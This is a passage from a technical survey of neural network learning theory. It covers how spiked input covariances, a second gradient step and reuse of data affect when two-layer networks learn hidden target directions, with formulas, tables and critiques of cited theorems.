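The proof requires a gradient batch much larger than $d$. In the proportional limit, $n$ is of order $d$, so $\eta\Delta$ does not vanish. In the spiked model, this term is isotropic noise, which lengthens every neuron by the same factor. Dandi and colleagues (2024) show that the bulk of the weights is actually anisotropic, so the spiked model is an approximation.

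The anisotropy comes from the batch itself. Each neuron's share of the remainder is a random combination of the same $n$ inputs, weighted by their labels. To leading order, its covariance is proportional to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i^2\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

Sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues of this matrix. At $n/d=4$, they would range from 0.25 to 2.25 times their average if all labels had the same size. In the tanh example with $\bar\eta=4$, under the isotropic model, the neurons have 15 percent extra variance in every direction. By this estimate, the true excess ranges from about 4 to 34 percent, depending on the direction.

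The good fit in Cui and colleagues' simulations is weak evidence on this point because their learning curves used a small step, $\eta/d=1$ in their convention. If the width equalled the dimension, as in their other simulations, the remainder added only about 4 percent to the neurons' variance at $n/d=1$, and less with more samples. An error in how the model distributes so little variance would barely change the predicted test error. A stricter test would combine a large $\bar\eta$ with a small batch, because the remainder's variance grows as $\bar\eta^2d/n$.

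One can also measure the anisotropy directly from the weights by subtracting the rank-one term $\eta c_1\hat\beta a^\top$ from $W_1$ and computing the neurons' mean squared projection onto the top eigenvector of the matrix above. In the isotropic model, this mean is $b/d$ in every direction. A clearly larger value means that the bulk depends on the particular samples in the batch. Repeating the step with ten times as many samples should remove most of the excess.

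## What changes when the input covariance has its own spike

So far the inputs have been isotropic, and only the labels could reveal the hidden direction. Real data usually varies more in some directions than in others, and those directions often help to predict the labels. The simplest model of this keeps the inputs Gaussian but stretches them along one unit vector $\mu$:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(0,\,I+\kappa\,\mu\mu^\top),\qquad f^*(x)=g\!\left(\frac{\langle x,\beta_*\rangle}{\sqrt{1+\kappa\rho_\mu^2}}\right),\qquad \rho_\mu=\langle\mu,\beta_*\rangle .$$

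Here $\kappa$ is the strength of the input spike, and $\rho_\mu$ is the cosine between the spike and the target direction. The division keeps the argument of $g$ standard Gaussian.

Principal component analysis of the inputs can now detect the spike direction $\mu$ without labels. By the BBP transition for covariance matrices, the sample covariance has an outlier eigenvalue when $\kappa$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$, a threshold of 0.5 at $n/d=4$. Because the sample covariance is computed from the inputs alone, we cannot tell from the outlier whether the labels depend on $\mu$.

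### An input spike in a random network

Wang and colleagues follow an input spike through a deep network with random, untrained weights. They scale the activation to mean square 1 and require $c_1\ne0$ and $\mathbb E[\sigma'']=0$. The activation turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the input kernel into $c_1^2\lambda+1-c_1^2$. The random weights then add noise, because a layer's $N$ neurons provide only $N$ random projections for computing the similarity of two inputs. This noise acts like sampling noise, so the map $z(s)$ applies again with the ratio $n/N$. A spike survives the layer only if the slope of the map is positive.

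Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the three-component Gaussian mixture used earlier (5000 samples in 15,000 dimensions). A strength $\theta$ corresponds to $\kappa=\theta^2d/n$. The layers have 15,000 neurons with an arctan activation, for which $c_1^2\approx0.96$. Their formulas give these alignments between each spike's eigenvector and its class-label vector:

| Signal strength | Input | After one layer | After two layers |
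|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.32 | no spike |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | no spike | no spike |
| Smallest surviving strength | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.19 |

All three spikes are visible in the inputs. Two remain visible after the first layer, and only the strongest remains visible after the second. Each lost spike is just below the threshold of the layer where it disappears.

Most of the loss of alignment comes from finite width. As $N/n$ grows, the noise from the random weights disappears and each layer preserves the eigenvectors. In simulations with a single signal of strength 2.5, wider networks kept the alignment through more layers. Training also helps, and with a signal of strength 1.8, the alignment could even increase with depth after 50 gradient steps.

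### The first gradient turns towards the input spike

With unequal variances, the mean of $\hat\beta$ is no longer parallel to $\beta_*$. Integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb E[yx]=c_1^*\,\frac{\beta_*+\kappa\rho_\mu\,\mu}{\sqrt{1+\kappa\rho_\mu^2}} .$$

Suppose $\kappa=10$ and $\rho_\mu=0.3$. With unlimited data, the alignment of $\hat\beta$ is 0.92 with $\mu$ but only 0.31 with $\beta_*$. More samples cannot fix this, because the error is in the mean. In the slides *Feature learning in two-layer neural networks under structured data*, Wu calls such a step a "warm start" because it does not recover $\beta_*$ but gives later steps a better starting point, if the overlap exceeds the chance level of $1/\sqrt d$.

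This failure is easy to mistake for success because the weights have a clear spike that correlates with the target. Comparing the top singular vector of $W_1$ with the top principal component of the inputs is a useful check. Multiplying $\hat\beta$ by the inverse of the input covariance removes the bias, but this requires estimating that covariance.

### When the spike points along the target

If $\mu=\beta_*$, the pull towards $\mu$ is useful. In *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2023) ask how strong the spike must be for a network to learn a polynomial target of degree $p$ and information exponent $k$ from a number of samples proportional to the dimension $d$. They let the spike strength scale as $\kappa\asymp d^{r_2}$ with $0\le r_2<1$.

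The spike amplifies the gradient. At a random start, the degree-$k$ part of one neuron's mean gradient along $\beta_*$ has size

$$\sqrt\kappa\,\Bigl(\frac{\kappa}{d}\Bigr)^{(k-1)/2}=\frac{\kappa^{k/2}}{d^{(k-1)/2}},$$

up to constants, while the sampling noise is of order 1 when $n\asymp d$. The signal matches the noise at $\kappa\asymp d^{1-1/k}$. For $H_3$ in 1000 dimensions, the isotropic signal is about 0.001, and a spike of strength 100 raises it to about 1.

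Ba and colleagues (2023) prove that one gradient step suffices when $r_2>1-1/k$. Their setup uses ReLU with random biases, a step slightly larger than $\sqrt N$, fresh data for the second layer, and a normalisation that keeps each neuron's input at mean square 1. For kernel ridge regression they find the exact limiting error. When $r_2$ lies between $1-1/\ell$ and $1-1/(\ell+1)$, the kernel learns only the parts of the target up to degree $\ell$, so learning a target of degree $p$ requires $r_2>1-1/p$.

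The network's requirement depends on the lowest degree in the target and the kernel's on the highest. In 1000 dimensions, ignoring constants, the required strengths are:

| Target contains | Kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| $H_2$ | 32 | 32 |
| $H_3$ | 100 | 100 |
| $H_2$ and $H_3$ | 100 | 32 |
| $H_1$ and $H_3$ | 100 | 1 |

Simulations at $n/d=5$ followed these powers of $d$, which suggests that the network's condition is close to necessary, although the theorem only shows that it is sufficient. Neither method is the best choice here, because one could find $\mu$ from the inputs alone and then fit a function of one variable, as Ba and colleagues (2023) acknowledge.

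### When the spike is only partly aligned

Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, also let the overlap shrink as the dimension grows, $|\rho_\mu|\asymp d^{-r_1}$. The overlap stays fixed at $r_1=0$ and falls to the level expected of a random direction at $r_1=1/2$. They train the first layer with gradient flow, the limit of many tiny gradient steps, and start all neurons from the same weights.

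A neuron can fail to learn the target direction even when the spike points exactly along it. Suppose the information exponent $k$ is at least 3, the flow keeps a ReLU neuron on the unit sphere, and the spike is at most of order $d^{(k-2)/(k-1)}$, or about 32 for $k=3$ and $d=1000$. Then, with probability at least 0.99, the neuron's cosine with the target never rises above order $1/\sqrt d$, even with unlimited data.

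This happens because the squared loss includes the neuron's mean square output, which is constant on the sphere when the inputs are isotropic. With a spike, this term grows as the neuron turns towards $\mu$, so the loss penalises that turn. Near a random start, the penalty's effect is linear in the cosine, while the signal scales as the cosine to the power $k-1$, so the penalty dominates. The one-step protocol avoids the problem because its small second-layer weights make the initial output negligible.

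Dividing each neuron's input by its standard deviation also removes the penalty. This is similar to batch normalisation, a standard layer in deep networks. The flow then finds the target, and the number of samples depends on the starting overlap $\delta_0$ between $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}\beta_*$, both scaled to length 1, where $\Sigma$ is the input covariance. If one also multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the estimated covariance (preconditioning), then

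$$n\approx d\,\delta_0^{-2(k-1)},\qquad \delta_0\asymp\begin{cases}d^{-1/2}& r_2<r_1\\ d^{\,r_2-r_1-1/2}& r_1<r_2<2r_1\\ d^{-(1-r_2)/2}& r_2>2r_1\end{cases}$$

is enough for a fixed accuracy, up to logarithms. Without preconditioning, the bound is larger by a factor of $d^{2r_2}$. For $k=4$ and $r_1=1/4$, a cosine of about 0.18 in 1000 dimensions, the bounds are:

| $\kappa$ at $d=1000$ | $r_2$ | Without preconditioning | With preconditioning |
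|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | $d^{4.4}$ | $d^{4}$ |
| 16 | 0.4 | $d^{3.9}$ | $d^{3.1}$ |
| 251 | 0.8 | $d^{3.2}$ | $d^{1.6}$ |

The bound for isotropic inputs is $d^4$, so a weak spike does not improve the bound and can make it worse. At $k=3$, the bound without preconditioning never falls below the isotropic $d^3$. These are upper bounds, so the true requirement could be lower.

A randomly oriented spike can also help. With $r_1=1/2$ and $r_2=0.8$, the preconditioned bound for $k=4$ is $d^{2.2}$. Stretching the inputs raises the target's cosine with $\mu$ from its chance value of 0.03 to about 0.45. A spike exactly orthogonal to the target has no such effect.

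Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also consider starting the neurons at $\mu$, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. If $\mu$ were known exactly, this would reduce the preconditioned bound in the middle row of the table from $d^{3.1}$ to $d^{1.3}$.

### Random features and Gaussian mixtures

A spike can in principle make even untrained features nonlinear. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition*, study this for spikes weaker than $\sqrt d$. The covariance of the features still has its linear equivalent, so any change must come from the correlation between features and labels. For neuron $j$ this correlation is

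$$\sum_k k!\,c_kc_k^*\,q_j^k,\qquad q_j=\frac{\langle w_j,\beta_*+\kappa\rho_\mu\mu\rangle}{\sqrt{1+\kappa\rho_\mu^2}} .$$

With isotropic inputs, $q_j$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, and only the linear term matters. Demir and Doğan prove that this remains true if $\kappa|\rho_\mu|/\sqrt{1+\kappa\rho_\mu^2}$ stays bounded. If it is unbounded, their equivalent model is a noisy polynomial whose degree can increase with $q_j$.

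In simulations with $d=400$ and $\kappa=20$, the best polynomial activation did no better than the best linear one for cosines up to 0.3, but did clearly better above 0.6. The coefficients matter too. For an aligned ReLU target, tanh features stayed equivalent to a linear model because tanh has no quadratic part to match the target's, while ReLU features did not stay equivalent.

The boundary is only a sufficient condition for linearity, and the true transition probably occurs at a stronger spike. With perfect alignment, $q_j$ is about $\sqrt{\kappa/d}$, so the quadratic terms of all $N$ neurons form a vector of length about $\sqrt N\,\kappa/d$. In the proportional limit, this length vanishes whenever $\kappa$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$, which includes the range the proof covers. The $\sqrt d$ scale also agrees with the kernel threshold $r_2=1/2$ for quadratic targets. The simulations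 used $\kappa=\sqrt d$, where the quadratic terms should start to matter.

Demir and Doğan (2024) also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars. They weakened the correlation by replacing true labels with random ones. The gap between random features and the linear model grew as the correlation increased.

Demir and Doğan (2025) analyze one gradient step on Gaussian mixtures in which each component has its own covariance, equal to the identity plus a few spikes. The labels may depend on the component as well as on one direction of the input. **The degree of the equivalent polynomial depends on the step size multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance.** With a single aligned spike, this is because the spike multiplies both the length of the mean of $\hat\beta$ and the typical projection of a new input by $\sqrt{1+\kappa}$. A spike with $\kappa=9$ therefore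 has about the same effect on the activation's input as a tenfold larger step. If a supposedly small step produces several spikes in the features, the cause may be a spike in the input covariance.

### One step against tuned ridge regression

The comparison method matters in all these cases. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) compare their network with a demanding baseline, ridge regression on the raw inputs with the best possible penalty. The network has several layers but no activation, and its width tends to infinity before $n$ and $d$ grow. The target is linear, $y=\langle x,\beta_*\rangle+\varepsilon$, and $n<d$.

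Let $K=XX^\top/d$ be the kernel of the raw inputs. One gradient step on all layers changes the kernel at layer $\ell$ to

$$K+a\,Kyy^\top K,\qquad a=\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\cdot\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}6 .$$

The rank-one term grows with depth as well as with the step size. Ridge regression with the new kernel, on the same data, gives

$$\hat f_{\text{step}}=(1+\lambda t)\,\hat f_{\text{ridge}},\qquad t=\frac{a\,y^\top K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y}{1+a\,y^\top K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}Ky}.$$

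The step therefore only multiplies the ridge prediction by a factor of at least 1. Ridge regression shrinks weak directions more than strong ones, so a larger penalty followed by this rescaling can suppress noise in the weak directions and still restore the signal along the spike.

With $\psi_1=n/d$ and noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that one step beats the best ridge regression if

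$$\frac{(1+\kappa\psi_1)^2}{\kappa(1+\kappa)(1-\psi_1)^2}<\frac{\rho_\mu^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}<\frac{(1+\kappa\psi_1)^3}{\kappa(1+\kappa)(1-\psi_1)^3}.$$

The lower bound requires the spike to be strong and aligned enough relative to the noise. The upper bound ensures that the best ordinary ridge penalty is positive. The condition is sufficient, so one step may also beat ridge regression outside this window. If $\kappa=0$ or $\rho_\mu=0$, provably no combination of step size and penalty can beat ridge regression with $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

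In the isotropic case, the error is the same for every target direction by symmetry, so we can average over all directions. For a random direction, ridge regression with this penalty is the Bayes-optimal predictor in the limit, so rescaling it cannot reduce the error.

For example, take $\psi_1=0.2$, $\kappa=10$, $\rho_\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2=1$. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25, and the window runs from 0.13 to 0.48. The target's mean square is 3.5. With $a\,n^2/d=10$, the formulas give a lowest error of about 0.93 after one step, compared with 1.08 for tuned ridge regression.

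This is an improvement, but a simpler method does better. The step only rescales the prediction, so we could choose the scale directly on held-out data. With the best scale, even the prediction $\langle x,\hat\beta\rangle$ has an error of about 0.80 in this example.

### What this implies for nonlinear networks

The isotropic result is consistent with the theorem that one constant step improves on random features, because random features are a weaker baseline. In the tanh example, tuned ridge regression on the raw inputs beat every network trained with a constant step.

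The isotropic result does not hold for nonlinear targets. After the largest step, a nonlinear network can fit functions that no ridge regression on the inputs can represent, even when the inputs are isotropic. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) proves that after a large step the features approximately follow a Gaussian distribution with a spiked covariance that depends on the target. The second layer can then benefit from this spike even though the inputs had none.

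Bhandarkar and Hanin also use the data differently. They take the step and fit the ridge regression on the same samples, so the new kernel only rescales the old prediction. When the ridge regression is fit on a fresh second batch, $\hat\beta$ adds information from the first batch, and one step could beat ridge regression on the second batch alone, even for isotropic inputs. A fair comparison would then fit ridge regression on both batches.

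## How to analyse a second step and the reuse of data

A single gradient step moves every neuron along one vector, $\hat\beta$, and for a target such as $H_3$ this vector contains only noise. Moniri and Hassani therefore add a second step, with step sizes $\eta_1=N^{\alpha_1}$ and $\eta_2=N^{\alpha_2}$, where both exponents lie in $[0,1/2)$. The second step can add several new directions to the weights. For $H_3$, one of them points partly towards the hidden direction, but only if both steps use the same samples.

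### Expanding the second gradient

Let $\hat y_i=\langle x_i,\hat\beta\rangle$ be the linear prediction for sample $i$. After the first step, the input of neuron $j$ on this sample is

$$z_{ij}+s_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}=\langle x_i,w_j\rangle,\qquad s_{ij}=\eta_1c_1\,\hat y_i\,a_j ,$$

where $w_j$ is the initial weight vector. The second gradient moves neuron $j$ in the direction

$$a_j\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\sigma'(z_{ij}+s_{ij})\,x_i .$$

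The shift $s_{ij}$ is of order $N^{\alpha_1-1/2}$, so the expansion used for the features works for $\sigma'$ too. The gradient becomes a sum of rank-one terms, with $(k+1)c_{k+1}$ in place of $c_k$:

$$\sum_{k\ge0}(k+1)\,c_{k+1}(c_1\eta_1)^k\;\hat\beta_{2;k}\,\bigl(a^{\circ(k+1)}\bigr)^\top,\qquad \hat\beta_{2;k}=\frac1nX^\top\bigl(y\circ\hat y^{\circ k}\bigr).$$

The $k=0$ term is again the linear estimator, computed on the second batch. For $k\ge1$, the estimator weights each input by its label times a power of the first step's prediction. Moniri and Hassani bound the rest of the gradient by order $N^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms, so it vanishes even after multiplication by $\eta_2$.

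The analysis uses the correlation loss, which decreases as the average product of output and label grows, and whose gradient does not contain the network's output. Squared error would subtract the output from each label in the gradient. The initial output is small here, and after the first step the output is still only of order $N^{\alpha_1-1/2}$, so the two losses give nearly the same second gradient.

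### How many directions the second step adds

The vector $a^{\circ(k+1)}$ has length of order $N^{-k/2}$, and $\hat\beta_{2;k}$ has length of order 1. In the updated weights, the $k$-th term therefore has norm of order

$$\eta_2\,\eta_1^k\,N^{-k/2}=N^{\alpha_2+k(\alpha_1-1/2)} .$$

A term survives if this exponent is at least zero, which gives the number of new terms:

$$\Lambda=\Bigl\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{1/2-\alpha_1}\Bigr\rfloor .$$

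An activation of degree $L$ allows at most $L-1$ of them. The table shows the exponents for four pairs of step sizes.

| $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_2$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |

**If $\alpha_1+\alpha_2<1/2$, the second step adds no new kind of direction.** The weights are then

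$$W_2\approx W_0+c_1\bigl(\eta_1\hat\beta+\eta_2\hat\beta_{2;0}\bigr)a^\top .$$

If both steps use the same batch, the two vectors are identical and the result equals one step of size $\eta_1+\eta_2$. If they use separate batches of equal size with equal step sizes, the sum of the two vectors is as accurate as a single estimate from all the samples. More data improves the linear estimate, but the network still learns only one direction.

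This case includes every constant first step, whatever the size of the second. It fits with *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, where Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) found that gradient descent with small constant learning rates left the weight spectrum unchanged, and proved that the bulks of the conjugate and neural tangent kernels stay the same.

$\Lambda$ counts the terms that do not vanish, but the number of spikes can be smaller. When $\alpha_2/(1/2-\alpha_1)$ is a whole number, as in the third row, the last term has norm of order 1, like the bulk, so whether it separates from the bulk depends on constants. A zero Hermite coefficient can also remove a term. For tanh, $c_2=0$, so the $k=1$ term is missing and the third row has only one new direction, from $k=2$.

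### Fresh and reused batches

The alignment of $\hat\beta_{2;k}$ with the target depends on what the prediction $\hat y_i$ contains. For a single-index target with $z=\langle x,\beta_*\rangle$, a reused sample has

$$\hat y\approx\frac dn\,y+c_1^*z+G,$$

where $G$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $(d/n)\,\mathbb E[y^2]$. The first term is the copy of the sample's own label, which is missing on a fresh sample. The inner products with the hidden direction therefore have different limits:

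$$\text{reused:}\quad\langle\beta_*,\hat\beta_{2;k}\rangle\to\mathbb E\Bigl[z\,y\Bigl(\frac dn\,y+c_1^*z+G\Bigr)^k\Bigr],$$

$$\text{fresh:}\quad\langle\beta_*,\hat\beta_{2;k}\rangle\to\mathbb E\bigl[z\,y\,(c_1^*z+G)^k\bigr].$$

In the fresh case, the $n$ in the variance of $G$ is the size of the first batch, because the noise comes from $\hat\beta$. The printed theorem uses the size of the second batch, which is inconsistent with its proof.

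Suppose the target has no linear part, so $c_1^*=0$. With fresh data, the limit is $\mathbb E[zy]\,\mathbb E[G^k]=0$ for every $k$. With reused data, the expansion contains $(d/n)^k\,\mathbb E[z\,y^{k+1}]$. The second gradient therefore correlates the inputs with a power of the label, which can have a linear part even when the label has none. Reusing data doesn't help in this way when the target is even, because every power of the label is then also even.

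Moniri and Hassani prove both limits for sums of single-index functions along orthogonal directions. The negative result depends on this restriction. The target $x_1+x_1x_2$ is not such a sum, and for it the same calculation with fresh data and $k=1$ gives an inner product of $\mathbb E[x_1^2x_2^2]=1$ with the second direction. The first step learned $x_1$, and the product of the labels and that prediction is correlated with $x_2$. A network whose activation has $c_2\ne0$ can therefore learn this direction without reusing data.

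### The target $H_3$

For noiseless labels $y=H_3(z)$, the $k=1$ direction is useless even with reuse, because $\mathbb E[zH_3^2]=0$ by symmetry. At $k=2$ the label appears cubed. Integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb E[zH_3^3]=9\,\mathbb E[H_2H_3^2]=9\times36=324,$$

and the terms containing $G$ vanish. The inner product with $\beta_*$ is therefore $324\,(d/n)^2$ with reused data and zero with fresh data. Moniri and Hassani checked the first value with $n=6000$ and $d$ between 600 and 12,000, averaging over 100 trials, and found good agreement.

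This is an inner product, not a cosine, and it can be far above 1 because $\hat\beta_{2;2}$ is a long vector. To get the alignment we also need the length, which depends on moments of $H_3$ up to the sixth. The same approximation for $\hat y$ gives these limits:

| $n/d$ | Inner product with $\beta_*$ | Alignment (squared cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.07 |
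| 70 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1000 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

The alignment stays low, and beyond about 70 samples per dimension more data lowers it further. Each label's share of its own prediction is $d/n$, so a very large batch dilutes the effect that the second step relies on. The vector also gets shorter, with a length of about 0.16 at $n/d=70$, so the steps must be larger for it to stand out from the bulk.

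### The simulation

In their simulation of $H_3$, Moniri and Hassani used a tanh network with $n=40{,}000$, $d=14{,}000$, $N=20{,}000$, $\alpha_1=0.3$ and $\alpha_2=0.4$. The first step left a single outlier along $\hat\beta$. When the second step reused the batch, it added another outlier whose singular vector aligned with the hidden direction, while the top singular vector still followed $\hat\beta$. When the second step used fresh data, neither singular vector aligned with the hidden direction.

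These settings are on the boundary, where the $k=2$ term has norm of order 1, so the exponents do not guarantee a second spike, but the constants favour one. In the limit, $\hat\beta_{2;2}$ has length about 256 at this sample ratio, so the $k=2$ term has norm about 66, while the bulk ends at 2.2.

The true norm is probably much smaller. Most of the 256 comes from a few samples with $|z|$ near 4, whose labels are around 50. For these samples the shift $s_{ij}$ is not small, so the expansion overestimates their effect. A norm of 66 would also be close to that of the first spike, about 63, and the two directions would mix, but they stayed separate in the simulation.

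If the 40,000 samples are split into two equal fresh batches, the part of the $k=2$ term that does not overlap with the first spike has a norm of about 2. This is above the threshold of 1.09, so the theory predicts a second spike here too, made entirely of noise.

### A missing factor in the reused case

The constants in the two-step theorem appear to be wrong for reused data. In the first gradient, sample $i$ enters neuron $j$ with weight $\sigma'(z_{ij})$. The copy of the label that this neuron receives is therefore

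$$\eta_1a_j\,\frac dn\,y_i\,\sigma'(z_{ij}),$$

whereas the theorem has the mean $c_1$ in place of $\sigma'(z_{ij})$. With fresh data this replacement is harmless. With reused data the same $z_{ij}$ appears again in the second gradient, so the two factors do not average separately. The part of the $k$-th term that contains $y^{k+1}$ should have the coefficient

$$\frac1{k!}\,\mathbb E\bigl[\sigma^{(k+1)}(z)\,\sigma'(z)^k\bigr]\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac1{k!}\,\mathbb E\bigl[\sigma^{(k+1)}(z)\bigr]\,\mathbb E\bigl[\sigma'(z)\bigr]^k .$$

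For tanh and $k=2$, the first expectation is about −0.49 and the product of means is about −0.13, so the signal is 3.7 times stronger than the theorem predicts. The theorem omits this difference because its proof applies a bound for data-independent weights to weights that already depend on the data.

The exponents and the contrast between fresh and reused batches do not change. The simulation of the inner product does not test the coefficient either, since it computes $\hat\beta_{2;2}$ from the data, not the weights. A direct test would use steps small enough for the expansion to hold, plot each neuron's component along $\beta_*$ against $a_j^3$, and measure the slope.

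### Data reuse in networks of fixed width

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) had already described this effect in narrow networks. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, they studied a fixed number of neurons trained on a batch of size proportional to $d$. They call the copying of labels "hidden progress" because it can happen before the weights have any component along the hidden direction.

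They prove that two steps on the same batch find every direction along which some polynomial of the label has a linear part. The proof requires a suitable step size and weight decay, and an analytic activation whose derivatives are all non-zero at the origin. It uses dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the many correlated neuron inputs with a small random process that accounts for their shared history. The result disproved a conjecture that reusing data could reduce the number of samples needed at exponent $k$ to no less than $d^{k/2}$.

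In their simulations, with $d=5000$, $n=3d$ and a single ReLU neuron, taking two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction of $H_3$. Taking each step on a fresh batch gave none, although this used more data in total. Both methods failed for the even target $H_4$.

Two other groups independently turned the idea into algorithms that process one sample at a time and use it twice. A step of order $1/d$ along $x$ changes the neuron's input on that sample by an amount of order 1, because $\lVert x\rVert^2\approx d$. The second gradient then contains

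$$y\,\sigma'\bigl(z+\rho_0\,y\,\sigma'(z)\bigr)\,x ,$$

where $\rho_0$ is a constant and $z$ is now the neuron's input. All powers of the label appear at comparable strength. In the linear-width analysis the shift is small, and each further power of the label costs a factor of $N^{\alpha_1-1/2}$.

In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and apply it from the original point. They prove weak recovery with order $d$ samples if some polynomial of the label has a linear part, and with order $d\log^2d$ for even polynomials. They also extend the result to multi-index targets.

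Lee, Oko and colleagues (*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, 2024) go further and prove a small test error for every single-index polynomial. The number of samples they use is $d$ times a power of $\log d$, with a constant that grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree.

| Source | Reuse | Changes to plain gradient descent | Samples for $H_3$ | Guarantee |
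|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandi, Troiani and colleagues | full batch, twice | weight decay, paired neurons | order $d$ | weak recovery |
| Arnaboldi and colleagues | each sample, twice | trial step, normalised weights, correlation loss | order $d$ | weak recovery |
| Lee and colleagues | each sample, twice | projection, normalisation, interpolation, random polynomial activations | $d$ times logarithms | small test error |
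| Moniri and Hassani | full batch, twice | correlation loss | order $d$ | non-zero inner product |

After each pair of steps, the interpolation in Lee and colleagues' algorithm pulls the weights back towards their previous position. This helps control the error from normalising the weights, which is quadratic in the step size. A smaller step would usually be enough, but here the useful signal comes from a high power of the label and shrinks even faster than the error as the step size decreases. Interpolation reduces the error more than the signal.

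These changes make the proofs possible but may not be necessary in practice. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary network of 1024 ReLU neurons on $H_3$, running gradient descent on one batch for 16,384 steps. The network reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to $d$, whereas online training did not achieve even weak recovery with far more samples.

### The first step must be large enough

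Reuse alone does not guarantee the improvement. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, vary the size $\eta$ of the first of the two steps on each sample. For $H_3$ and a suitable polynomial activation, their formula reduces to

$$n\approx\min\Bigl(d^2,\ \frac{d}{(\eta d)^2}\Bigr)$$

for $\eta$ up to order $1/d$, ignoring logarithms and constants. In 1000 dimensions, $\eta=1/d$ requires about a thousand samples and $\eta=0.1/d$ about 100,000. Below about $0.03/d$, the requirement returns to the million samples of online training. The condition $\alpha_1+\alpha_2\ge1/2$ plays a similar role in wide networks, since it also requires a first step large enough for the activation's curvature to matter.

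Tsiolis and colleagues also show that the first layer does not have to be trained on the same sample twice. Instead, each sample can update the second layer and then the first. The updated second-layer weight contains the label, so the first-layer gradient contains the square of the label. For $H_3$, this reduces the number of samples needed from about $d^2$ to about $d$ if the second layer's step is large enough.

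*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) recovers the order-$d$ count for polynomials, but finds that two-step reuse may not be the best method for harder, non-polynomial targets. At generative exponent 3 or more, the paper's method needs a more general label transformation.

### More than two passes

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that using each sample twice is equivalent to one pass with a modified loss. To find a benefit of reuse that a modified loss cannot explain, they study the even target $z^2$, for which one pass needs order $d\log d$ samples.

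With the correlation loss and a quadratic neuron, even unlimited passes do not help. Gradient flow then finds the top eigenvector of

$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

The hidden direction contributes an eigenvalue of about 6. The largest label is about $2\log n$, and the sample with that label contributes an eigenvalue of about $4(d/n)\log n$, which is 8.3 for $d=1000$ and $n=4000$. The top eigenvector therefore aligns with this single extreme sample instead of the hidden direction.

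Truncating the quadratic function in both the target and the neuron removes the extreme labels. Kovačević and colleagues prove that full-batch training then achieves weak recovery with order $d$ samples, while a single pass over the data still needs $d\log d$. With the squared loss and a small initialization, about $\log d$ steps are enough to recover the direction exactly in the limit. Full-batch training reduces the number of samples by only a factor of $\log d$, but this reduction comes from reusing the data, not from transforming the labels.

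No comparable result exists for nonlinear networks of linear width. Moniri and Hassani analyse only two steps, exclude exponents of $1/2$, and do not calculate the test error. They assume polynomial activations and targets, but expect the results to hold whenever the Hermite coefficients decay fast enough, as their tanh simulation suggests. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) covers many steps at proportional width, but only for linear networks, where a few eigenvalues separate from a bulk that does not change. Without a nonlinear activation, these networks cannot turn a reused label into the powers that reveal $H_3$.

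## How to predict when directions missing from the gradient are learned

Two gradient steps on the same batch reveal the hidden direction of $H_3$, but not that of an even target such as $z^2$. For $z^2$, no fixed number of steps is enough when $n$ is proportional to $d$. Training can still find the direction later, because the loss may curve downwards along it. Random-matrix theory predicts how many samples this requires.

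Montanari and Wang make this prediction for a network of fixed width $m$. They train only the first layer, with full-batch gradient descent on a single data set. Their thresholds are values of the sample ratio $n/d=\psi_1$, which they write as $\delta$.

### Easy and hard directions

Let $z$ be the vector of an input's projections onto the hidden directions. A subspace $U$ of the hidden directions is hard if

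$$\mathbb E\bigl[P_Uz\,\big|\,y,\,P_U^\perp z\bigr]=0,$$

where $P_U$ projects onto $U$ and $P_U^\perp$ onto the remaining hidden directions. Knowing the label and all the other projections then gives no information about the average of $z$ along $U$. The hard subspace is the largest subspace with this property, and the easy subspace is its orthogonal complement.

The simplest example of a direction that is hard to learn is phase retrieval, $y=z^2$, named after imaging problems in which a detector records intensities but not phases. The label determines $|z|$ but leaves both signs equally likely, so $\mathbb E[z\,|\,y]=0$. When $y=H_3(z)$, the direction is easy to learn because the Hermite expansion of $y^3$ has a linear term.

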